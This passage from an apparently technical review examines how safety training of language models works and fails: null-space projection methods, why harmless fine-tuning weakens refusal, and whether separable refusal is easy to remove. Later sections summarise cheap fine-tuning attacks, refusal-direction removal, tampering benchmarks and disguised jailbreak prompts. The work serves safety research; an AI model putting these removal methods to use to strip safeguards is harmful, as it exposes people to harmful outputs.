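On a harmful request at (1, 0, 2), the original row changes the output by 10 and the projected row changes it by 6. Lengthening the projected row to (0, 0, 5) raises its effect to 10, and the mean squared change on general inputs is only 0.0025. But on a harmful request at (1, 1, 0), which resembles an ordinary input at this layer, the original row changes the output by 6 and the projected row has no effect at any length.

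### What the two guarantees cover

Niu and colleagues prove that the projected update preserves the outputs WK and that a small enough step along the projected gradient does not increase the safety loss.

The first guarantee is exact only if ΔK is zero, and it covers only the sampled inputs. Adding examples can only shrink an exact null space, since the update has to meet another condition for each new input. Protecting capability more therefore leaves less room for learning safety. Raising the threshold leaves more room but protects capability less, because it also counts directions that general tasks use slightly as null.

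The second guarantee follows from the dot product between the original and projected gradients, which equals the squared length of the projected one and so can't be negative. In the example it is

(4, 2, 3)·(0, 0, 3) = 9

The dot product of the original gradient with itself is 29. For the same small step size, the projected gradient therefore reduces the safety loss at 9/29, or 31%, of the original rate. The missing 69% is Young's tax rate for this gradient. If the gradient had been (4, 2, 0.1), the projected step would reduce the loss at only 0.05% of the original rate. The guarantee would still hold, but training would make almost no progress. Only experiments can show whether enough of the safety gradient lies in the null space for training to work.

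### Results against other methods

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with NSPO and with several existing methods, three of which are in the table. DPO-S trains on preferences for safe answers over unsafe ones, W-DOOR trains the model to refuse and makes harmful answers less likely, and BFPO trains on safety and helpfulness preferences together. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model.

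| Model | Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
| | DPO-S | 5.7 | 14.8 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 93.6 |
| | W-DOOR | 2.8 | 30.5 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 91.6 |
| | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 97.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 94.4 |
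| | DPO-S | 18.3 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 94.5 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 76.0 |
| | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

NSPO greatly reduced harmful answers with almost no loss of capability. The largest drop was Llama's 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. No other score fell by more than 0.71 points in either model across the seven benchmarks, which also covered coding and harder mathematics. BFPO preserved capability slightly better overall, but it also used helpfulness data in training and improved safety much less.

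SORRY-Bench was the hardest safety test for NSPO. The only methods that beat NSPO on it were W-DOOR in Qwen, and DPO-S and one other method in Llama. All three lost a lot of capability, with GSM8K scores falling by 13 to 24 points. One possible explanation is that the model represents some harmful requests much like ordinary ones, as with (1, 1, 0) in the example, so refusing them requires changes along directions that general tasks use. But the methods differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

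For the same reason, the table can't show how much the projection contributed. A better comparison is between NSPO and the same reinforcement learning without the projection. Without the projection or the usual penalty, the models became safe but lost considerable capability. Adding the penalty preserved their capability, but their safety improved much less. Only training with the projection made the models safe and preserved their capability. It was also faster than training with the penalty, taking 85 seconds per step for Llama instead of 108.

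How the researchers chose the null space had surprisingly little effect on the results. Raising the threshold a hundredfold hardly changed Qwen's scores. Qwen scored 83.2 on GSM8K when they built the projection only from coding examples, and 82.9 when they built it only from mathematics. The first guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, so it does not imply this result. Coding and mathematics may produce activations along mostly the same directions, so that protecting one would protect the other.

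The experiments show that NSPO can strengthen refusal, but not that it could teach refusal to a base model, because both models tested already refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. A stronger tendency to refuse would most likely cause problems on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and none of the seven capability benchmarks measures whether a model refuses these.

### Protecting the loss instead of the activations

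The idea of projecting updates comes from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. An early method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. Later methods removed the part of an update that interferes with old tasks. Sheng and colleagues trace their projection to a 2021 continual-learning method by Shipeng Wang and colleagues and to AlphaEdit, which edits individual facts in a language model while protecting unrelated ones.

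*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats safety training as the new task and general capability as the old one. Its method, orthogonal gradient projection, is the one from the first section that keeps updates orthogonal to the gradients of a few reference datasets. It therefore protects the model's average error on those datasets instead of its activations. If gᵢ is the gradient of the error Lᵢ on dataset i, a small weight change Δθ changes that error by

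Lᵢ(θ + Δθ) − Lᵢ(θ) ≈ gᵢ·Δθ

The projection makes the right-hand side zero. The researchers prove that the projected safety gradient improves safety faster than any other direction that meets this condition.

This constraint is much looser than NSPO's. In the main experiments, the researchers used two reference datasets with 200 examples each, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, so they removed at most two directions out of billions. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the only reference gradient points along (1, 0, 0). The safety gradient (4, 2, 3) becomes (0, 2, 3), which reduces the safety loss at 45% of the original rate instead of NSPO's 31%. But the mean squared change in the layer's output on general inputs is now about 4. For small steps, the average error stays the same only because improvements in some answers offset declines in others.

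The approximation also ignores curvature. If the error is a + 10b², its gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 0), so the method allows any step along b. A step of 0.1 raises the error by 0.1, but a step of 1 raises it by 10.

The table shows results after fine-tuning on refusals followed by preference training. StrongReject measures how well the model withstands disguised harmful requests, and a higher score means a safer model. SimpleQA is a set of difficult factual questions. "General data" means the researchers mixed 10,000 ordinary examples into the training instead of using the projection.

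| Model | Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| | Ordinary | 99.9 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| | With general data | 75.7 | 59.2 | 4.1 | 66.7 |
| | With projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| | Ordinary | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| | With general data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
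| | With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

The projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability and kept far more of the safety gain than mixing in general data did. But Llama still lost almost 10 points on IFEval, and Qwen's MMLU score was lower with the projection than without it.

The paper's headline figure makes the improvement look broader than it was. The figure is the average percentage change across ten benchmarks, and for Qwen the projection raised it from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that increase come from SimpleQA, where accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. This small gain has a large effect on the average because each change is measured relative to the original model's score, which was only 3.3% on SimpleQA.

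It is still surprising that removing two directions had any effect, because a random gradient in billions of dimensions would have almost no component along them. The improvement suggests that ordinary safety gradients point partly in directions that raise the error on general tasks.

The choice of reference data mattered in some tests. With preference training alone, protecting only helpfulness gave Qwen a SimpleQA score of 1.9, and protecting only truthfulness gave it 3.2. But in a fine-tuning test, 200 mathematics problems were enough as reference data to raise the SimpleQA score from 0.8 to 3.4. A subspace computed only once, at the start, protected factual recall poorly.

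One experiment comes close to comparing the two kinds of constraint directly. It included gradient projection memory, an older continual-learning method that, like NSPO, protects the directions that activations use. After Qwen was fine-tuned on refusals, the older and new methods scored similarly on MMLU (73.0 and 73.2) and StrongReject (86.7 and 87.4). The new method did better on SimpleQA (3.6 against 1.1), while the older one refused more of the toxic WildChat requests (61.6% against 57.6%). The experiment covers only one model and one kind of training, so it doesn't show which constraint is better in general.

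### Leaving the weights alone

AlphaSteer, by Sheng and colleagues, adds a correction Δ̃Ph to each activation h, where P removes the directions that harmless prompts use. The researchers compute Δ̃ with a single formula, a form of least squares, instead of training it step by step.

They built P from 14,000 harmless prompts. Unlike Niu and colleagues, who set a threshold on the eigenvalues, they treat a fixed share of the eigenvalues, starting with the smallest, as zero. This guarantees that some directions are available for the correction, but harmless prompts may still have components along them. In the three-dimensional example, treating two thirds of the directions as null would include the one whose average squared value is 1.

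AlphaSteer raised the average refusal rate across seven ways of disguising harmful requests from 48% to 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 97% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 25% to 98% in Gemma 2 9B. Adding the refusal direction to every activation raised the rate to at least 99% but ruined performance on ordinary tasks. Another method adds the refusal direction only when an activation is similar enough to known harmful ones. It scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks in all three models, apparently because its rule classified mathematics problems as harmful. With AlphaSteer, no mathematics score fell by more than two points, though each benchmark had only 100 questions.

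A constraint with the same name can offer much weaker protection. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adds a correction while the model is running, projected to be orthogonal to the main directions of activations on neutral prompts. AlphaSteer projects the activation, so its correction nearly vanishes on harmless prompts, whereas DNAlign projects the correction, which can still be large on those prompts. Suppose that neutral activations use only the first two dimensions and the correction is (0, 0, 2). The two are orthogonal, but a word score with the readout (1, 1, 0.5) still changes by 1. The score stays the same only if the correction lies in the null space of the readout, which orthogonality to the activations does not ensure.

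### Ordinary training and constrained training

NSPO's results show that training can strengthen refusal in Llama and Qwen by changing the models in directions that general tasks barely use. They do not show that ordinary safety training uses those directions. In the three-dimensional example, the updates (4, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 5) have the same effect on the harmful request at (1, 0, 2). Ordinary training makes the first update because it reduces the safety loss fastest, and nothing in the safety data penalises its effect on other tasks. NSPO's success is therefore compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that ordinary safety updates have no distinct subspace.

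A low alignment tax is also weak evidence for the null-space account, because developers can achieve one without projection. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the tax to training a model on answers it would not have written itself. Imitating those answers in full changes the model's general reasoning as well as its decision to refuse, so its method concentrates training on the tokens that matter for safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) also limits training to such tokens and reports very little loss on five capability benchmarks, using only 100 harmful examples and no general data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pre-training data and reports a marginal effect on capability.

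None of the experiments with NSPO, orthogonal gradient projection or AlphaSteer tested whether the safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* came closest, with a test that used strings of text optimised to prevent refusal. These succeeded against 54% of requests after ordinary preference training of Qwen and 24% after training with the projection. But resisting unusual prompts is different from resisting changes to the weights, and the projection doesn't limit later changes to the model because it constrains only the safety update.

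Other researchers have used null spaces to constrain the later fine-tuning instead. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) allows only updates that leave activations on harmful prompts unchanged, and reports that harmfulness stayed low even when up to 20% of the training data was unsafe. This works only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies the restriction. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a layer that blocks gradients from harmful examples. They found that the model complied with harmful requests about as often after malicious fine-tuning as before, but they assume that the attacker cannot remove or bypass the layer.

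## Why does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusal?

Developers often fine-tune a released chat model for uses such as tutoring or customer service. This can weaken refusal even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the share of answers to which a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harmfulness score.

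| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Ordinary data did much less damage than harmful data, but a company that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca in good faith would still have made it far less safe. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced the final figure only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Later work found the same problem with narrower tasks. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code made Llama 2 and Mistral easier to attack. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two other models became substantially less safe after training on mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than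 after training on harmful data.

But refusal does not always weaken. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, science and reading tasks, then tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. Both models with eight billion weights ended about as safe as they had started.

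Some of the apparent harm was measurement error. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B seemed to give harmful answers to 49% of requests, up from 27%. Many of these answers were single letters, which the automated judge often labelled unsafe. Results also depended on the test. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model looked safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

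### Why unrelated updates should miss

If refusal depends on a small subspace of the weights, it is surprising that unrelated training affects it at all. In a model with seven billion weights and a safety subspace of 1,000 dimensions, a random update would on average have only one seven-millionth of its squared length inside that subspace. An update from training on mathematics should therefore lie almost entirely outside the safety subspace.

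Training on harmless data may weaken refusal because, from the start, it changes some of the same directions that safety training changes. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, updates for mathematics and safety overlapped more than chance would predict.

Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026) that fine-tuning could weaken refusal even if the training path starts at right angles to the directions that matter for safety. In their theory, the path later curves into those directions.

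### How the training path can curve

The theory measures damage to a safety skill as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to good responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. It assumes that the model starts out ideal at this skill, so the damage from a very small weight change Δ has no first-order part:

damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the model's outputs change when its weights move in each direction. A move of 0.1 along a direction with a Fisher value of 4 changes the outputs by ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. The same move along a direction with a value of 0.0004 changes them by 0.000002. The few directions with the largest values span the sensitive subspace.

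Springer and colleagues then set out three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Nearly all the Fisher information for the skill lies in a small sensitive subspace.
- The gradient of the new task is almost orthogonal to that subspace at the start.
- The curvature of the new task's error pushes the training path into the subspace.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how the path can curve. Both weights start at 0, refusal depends only on b, and the error on the new task is

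L = −a − ab

At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training changes only a. Once a is above zero, raising b also reduces the error, so b starts to move as well. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. Training therefore changes the safety weight, b, even though the first step left it unchanged. If the error had been just −a, b would never have moved.

In the general case, let g be the new task's gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives of its error, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If training follows the gradient continuously, the weights after a short time t have moved by

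Δ(t) ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

The first term is the original direction and the second is the bend. In the toy model, Hg = (0, 1), which points entirely along b.

### The fourth-power law

Let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace. Multiplying a weight change by F^½ scales each direction by the square root of its Fisher value, so half the squared length of the result is the damage. The third condition requires that

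|F^½PHg| ≥ γ

for some positive number γ. If the initial gradient has no component in the sensitive subspace, and t is small enough to ignore higher-order terms, the drift into that subspace, measured in these scaled units, is at least γt²/2. The damage is therefore at least

½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. In the toy model, suppose b has a Fisher value of 4. Then γ is √4 × 1 = 2 and the bound is t⁴/2. At t = 0.1, b is about 0.005 and the damage is ½ × 4 × 0.005² = 0.00005, which matches the bound. At t = 0.2, the damage is 0.0008. Damage that grows this way is barely noticeable at first but then rises quickly. Springer and colleagues offer this as an explanation for sudden losses of safety.

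Their paper states the law as λγ²t⁴, where the extra factor λ is the smallest Fisher value in the sensitive subspace. The definition of γ already includes the Fisher information, so this counts it twice. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the extra factor. For a single model, the factor only changes a constant that the paper leaves unspecified, but it would mislead anyone comparing models. In the toy model, doubling b's Fisher value doubles the damage, while the formula with the extra factor predicts four times the damage. The factor would be correct if γ measured the bend without the Fisher scaling, as it does in an informal version of the theorem near the start of the paper.

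### Gaps in the proof

The law describes only the start of training, and even there the proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for damage omits terms that grow with the cube of the distance the weights move. That distance is roughly proportional to t, so the omitted terms can be as large as a constant times t³. When t is 0.01, t³ is 100 times as large as t⁴, so these terms could cancel the t⁴ damage that the proof is meant to guarantee.

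The gap partly closes if the starting direction has no first-order effect on the model's refusals. The leading term in the damage then can't be cubic, because a cubic term changes sign with t and this measure of damage can't be negative. The damage would grow with at least the fourth power of t, but other second-order effects could make the constant larger or smaller than γ²/8. In practice, a gradient that is only nearly orthogonal also has a small direct effect, which grows with t and can outweigh the effect of the bend early on.

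The sensitive subspace may also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues extend the proof to this case, but the guaranteed drift falls to (γ/2 − ρ)t², where ρ bounds the rotation's effect. If ρ is more than half of γ, the proof no longer guarantees any drift.

Whether the theory applies to real models depends mostly on the size of γ. Springer and colleagues did not compute it because they thought the curvature calculation would take too much computation. The full matrix H is too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, but the condition needs only the product Hg, which researchers can estimate by moving the weights slightly along g and measuring the change in the gradient. A direct test therefore looks possible, at least with an approximate sensitive subspace.

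The paper also concludes that null-space projections protect safety only temporarily, but this does not follow from the theorem, which describes ordinary, unconstrained training. In the toy model, removing the b component from every step keeps b at exactly 0, however strongly the error curves. A fixed projection could still fail if the sensitive subspace rotates far enough in practice.

Experiments with projection give mixed results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which projects a finished update onto the directions in which alignment changed the model. For the larger Llama model trained on mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests, compared with 6.9% for ordinary LoRA, and lost less than a point of accuracy. After science training, it gave harmful answers more often than ordinary LoRA (6.7% against 3.6%) and was four points less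 accurate.

### What the overlap scores measured

In the first of two sets of experiments, Springer and colleagues tested whether Fisher information for safety is concentrated in a few directions. They compressed each weight matrix to 4,096 random dimensions and estimated the Fisher information from the gradients on 100 safe responses. The eigenvalues fell sharply after the first few. Some concentration was inevitable, because an estimate from 100 responses can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The experiment did not compare safety with an ordinary task, so it does not show that safety is unusually concentrated.

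The second set tested whether an update's overlap with these directions predicts how much harm it does. For each weight matrix, they flattened the change into a vector, compressed it to the same 4,096 dimensions to get a vector w, and computed

overlap score = wᵀFw

This score grows with the size of the update and has no upper limit, unlike the subspace overlap used in earlier sections. Doubling every weight change quadruples the score, so a high score may mean that training moved the weights further rather than in a more dangerous direction.

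Two small models were fine-tuned on seven datasets, either with LoRA or by changing all the weights. Another model rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
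| Mathematics, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, the overlap scores mostly distinguished the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. Scores for training on bad medical or risky financial advice were similar to those for openly harmful answers, while scores for the first three datasets in the table were much lower. But bad advice is hardly harmless, so this result does little to explain why harmless data weakens refusal.

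The selected Alpaca examples are a better test because they look ordinary, but an earlier study picked them out as especially damaging. They raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, yet their overlap score did not clearly stand out from those of the safe datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. Mathematics problems also fit the explanation poorly. They raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, nearly as high as bad medical advice did, although they are in the group with low overlap scores.

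With LoRA, the overlap scores did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, making the original Fisher information a poor guide, or that predicting LoRA's effects requires the curvature they could not compute. The LoRA results also conflict with their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either summaries or mathematics.

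None of these experiments tests the fourth-power law. The overlap score uses the final update, which could have reached the sensitive directions by curving into them or by moving along them from the first step. Measuring damage repeatedly early in training would help distinguish the two. If the initial gradient already has a component in the sensitive subspace, doubling the training time should multiply the damage by about 4 instead of 16.

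### Watching the weights move

In the closest available check, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of three chat models during LoRA training on ordinary instructions. They first trained copies of each model on harmful answers and used the resulting weight changes as "danger directions". To get a safety direction, they trained another copy on preferences for safe answers. They then measured how far ordinary training moved the model along each direction.

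Early in training, Qwen3 8B's weights moved quickly along the danger directions, reaching a distance of about 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero.

The late collapse in safety resembles what the theory predicts, but the movement does not. Drift that grows with t² should start slowly and speed up, whereas here it started fast and slowed down. This does not directly refute the theory, because the danger directions are not the theory's sensitive subspace, and a run of this length may go well beyond the period the theory covers. A simpler explanation is that the model stays safe up to a certain amount of movement and then fails. The safety of Llama 3.1 8B declined more evenly when it was trained on Alpaca, so the collapse is not always sudden.

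Part of the movement may also come from the kind of training rather than from danger. Wang and colleagues found the danger directions by training on example answers, as they did for the ordinary instructions, but derived the safety direction from preferences. Any two runs of the same kind may move the weights in similar ways, as the mathematics and harmful updates did in Ponkshe's experiments.

Still, the directions carry information about safety. Wang and colleagues scored individual Dolly examples by whether training on them would move the model more towards danger or towards safety. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the dangerous end of the ranking, Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to 71% of harmful questions, compared with 3% after fine-tuning on 1,000 from the safe end. Some examples in harmless datasets weaken refusal far more than others, and the initial direction of an example's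 update helps identify them. This suggests that direct overlap is at least part of the explanation.

### A broken route to refusal

In a rival account, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that safety training mainly connects a model's existing recognition of harm to refusal. On this account, fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the connection near the model's output but leaves the recognition intact.

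They gave two chat models 256 additional safety examples, after which both refused every harmful request in the test. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. Each cell in the table lists the scores before fine-tuning, after 100 examples and after 5,000 examples.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0% → 85.7% → 74.8% | 66.5 → 52.5 → 30.6 |
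| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0% → 24.5% → 58.8% | 66.5 → 67.5 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 0% → 72.4% → 69.4% | 74.0 → 70.9 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 0% → 0.1% → 21.2% | 74.0 → 74.1 → 71.6 |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability after 100 examples as mild. That is fair for Qwen, which lost 3 points on MMLU, but Llama lost 14. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored only slightly above the 25% it would get by guessing, so the damage went far beyond refusal. The LoRA results are better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because Llama answered 59% of harmful requests while losing only 2 points on MMLU.

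They also found that training on examples whose gradients least resemble those of harmful examples still weakens refusal. After training on the 100 such examples in Alpaca, Llama answered 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after training on random examples. Strong resemblance at the start of training therefore makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. This is compatible with the curvature theory, although the test measured resemblance to harmful gradients, not overlap with the sensitive subspace.

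The Fisher measurements are harder to interpret. In the starting model, the largest direction held 49% of the measured Fisher information for safety and 27% for science questions, which supports the idea that safety is more concentrated. The additional safety training then reduced the largest safety values about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the value for one matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the route to refusal fragile again.

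But this rise may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate averages squared gradients on the refusals the model should give, and these gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain to refuse. Suppose a single weight controls the probability of refusal, p, through the usual logistic curve. The gradient of log p is then 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.25, so a drop in the refusal rate alone could raise the estimate 2,500-fold. This would explain why the values fell after safety training and rose again later, but not why they rose only in the last layers.

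Guo and colleagues converted the model's internal state at every layer into word scores, using the map that the model normally applies only after its last layer. They then compared the scores for words that begin refusals with those for words that begin compliant answers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal signal was still present but outweighed.

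They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where it chooses its first word. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. Only normalisation and the final map to words come after that layer, so copying its output almost amounts to copying the answer and would work wherever the damage had occurred. Copying activations at earlier layers restored less, which suggests that the fine-tuned later layers no longer turned the safe model's activations into a refusal.

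### Erased, disconnected or outweighed?

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples was enough to reduce the share of harmful requests answered to 0%, and 50 were enough to restore refusal after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the model's internal knowledge of what is harmful.

The toy safety component from an earlier section helps to separate the possibilities. It reads harm from the third entry and adds a matching push towards refusal, which is 2u for a harmful request at (1, 0, 2). Fine-tuning could stop the refusal in several ways:

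- Erased: the request's activation becomes (1, 0, 0), so the model no longer registers harm.
- Disconnected: the activation is still (1, 0, 2), but the component that adds u is gone.
- Outweighed: the component still adds 2u, but fine-tuning has added a stronger push towards answering.

All of these produce the same answers. Quick recovery counts against erasure, because a model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would have to relearn the difference from a handful of examples. Other evidence also counts against erasure. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal remained even after training on harmful requests, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal in audio models but preserved their detection of harm.

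Recovery is weaker evidence about whether the route to refusal was disconnected or outweighed. A few examples might reduce a competing push, or they might build a new connection from an existing harm signal. Arditi and colleagues found that base models have such a signal before any safety training. To show that something from safety training survived, researchers would need to compare how many examples recovery takes with how many it took to teach refusal initially. Sun and colleagues made this comparison in monkeys, which relearned a force field faster than they had first learned it. Guo and colleagues used 256 examples for their smaller round of safety training, but did not show that 50 would have been too few.

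One test required no retraining. When the fine-tuned Llama's answers were made to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. In a version that had received about 10,000 safety examples, the share fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must already have been able to produce refusals. But an apology usually leads to a refusal whatever the request, so the test does not show that the model still connected harm with refusing.

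Recovery could also be less selective than the safety scores make it appear, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Guo and colleagues do not report whether the repaired models refused harmless requests. In some cases, recovery also reduced other abilities. In models trained on about 10,000 safety examples and then 5,000 harmless ones, it lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions from 66% to 56% for Llama and from 79% to 66% for Qwen.

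*Unforgotten Safety* describes the loss of refusal as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. This can fit the routing account if the model still recognises harm but loses the connection from that recognition to refusal. But in the Llama model from the table, the 50 safety examples restored refusal after training on 5,000 harmless ones, while the MMLU score rose only from 30.6 to 32.7. Unless the model was refusing everything, it regained its safety behaviour but not most of its lost capability.

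## If safety is separable, must it be easy to remove?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them, and the developer can't recall the copies. In such open-weight models, separability looks like a weakness. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that refusal is easy to remove because safety training gives it isolated pathways instead of integrating it with the rest of the model. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

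- The safety component has little effect on capability.
- Someone who holds the weights can locate it.
- Removing it is cheap.
- Therefore, separable safety offers weak protection in an open-weight model.

### Which premises hold?

The evidence mostly supports the claim that refusal can be removed with little loss of capability. Removing one direction usually lowered scores on knowledge and mathematics tests only slightly, though there is less evidence on judgement and long answers.

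Separability does not guarantee that anyone can locate the safety component, but Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in every model they tested. Li and colleagues showed that safety regions in the weights are harder to locate. Someone fine-tuning a model does not need to locate either, though, because the gradient determines which weights change.

Removal is also cheap. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it for less than $0.20.

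A broad test supports this conclusion. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with up to eight billion weights. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility, and counted only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a capability test. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Without the capability limit, one version of Qwen3 8B looked very harmful, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. In a smaller test, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with.

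This shows that refusal is weak protection in open models, but not that separability is the reason. The argument also depends on the safety component being concentrated in a few places. Suppose the toy model had ten extra entries that were all zero on ordinary requests, and it refused whenever any of them was high. Safety would be separable, because removing all ten would leave capability intact. But if a harmful request raised all ten, the model would still refuse it after nine were removed.

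### Users without the weights

Users of a hosted model can't read its activations or edit its weights, so they can't remove a safety component directly. The provider can also monitor and filter requests and answers, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance*. If the provider sells fine-tuning, it can screen the training data and repair the model afterwards. These checks are imperfect, because customers can disguise harmful data, but the developer of an open model can't impose them at all.

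The structure of refusal still matters in hosted models, because a prompt can act on it indirectly. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) studied disguised requests that obtained harmful answers from three models. On average, the disguises shifted the models' activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the disguises stopped working. However, a user of a hosted model has to find a prompt that has this effect, while someone with the weights can remove the component for every request at once.

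### Does entanglement protect safety?

Even if separable safety is easy to remove, safety that is entangled with capability is robust only if the sole way to stop a refusal is to delete something.

Suppose refusal and capability both depend on the toy model's first entry. The capability readout is (1, 1, 0), and the model refuses when the first entry exceeds a push towards answering, which is set at 4. The model answers an ordinary request at (2, 1, 0) and refuses a harmful one at (5, 1, 0). Deleting the first entry would stop the refusal but also cut the readout's value on the harmful request from 6 to 1. Fine-tuning could instead raise the push from 4 to 6. The model would then answer the harmful request, and the readout's value would stay at 6.

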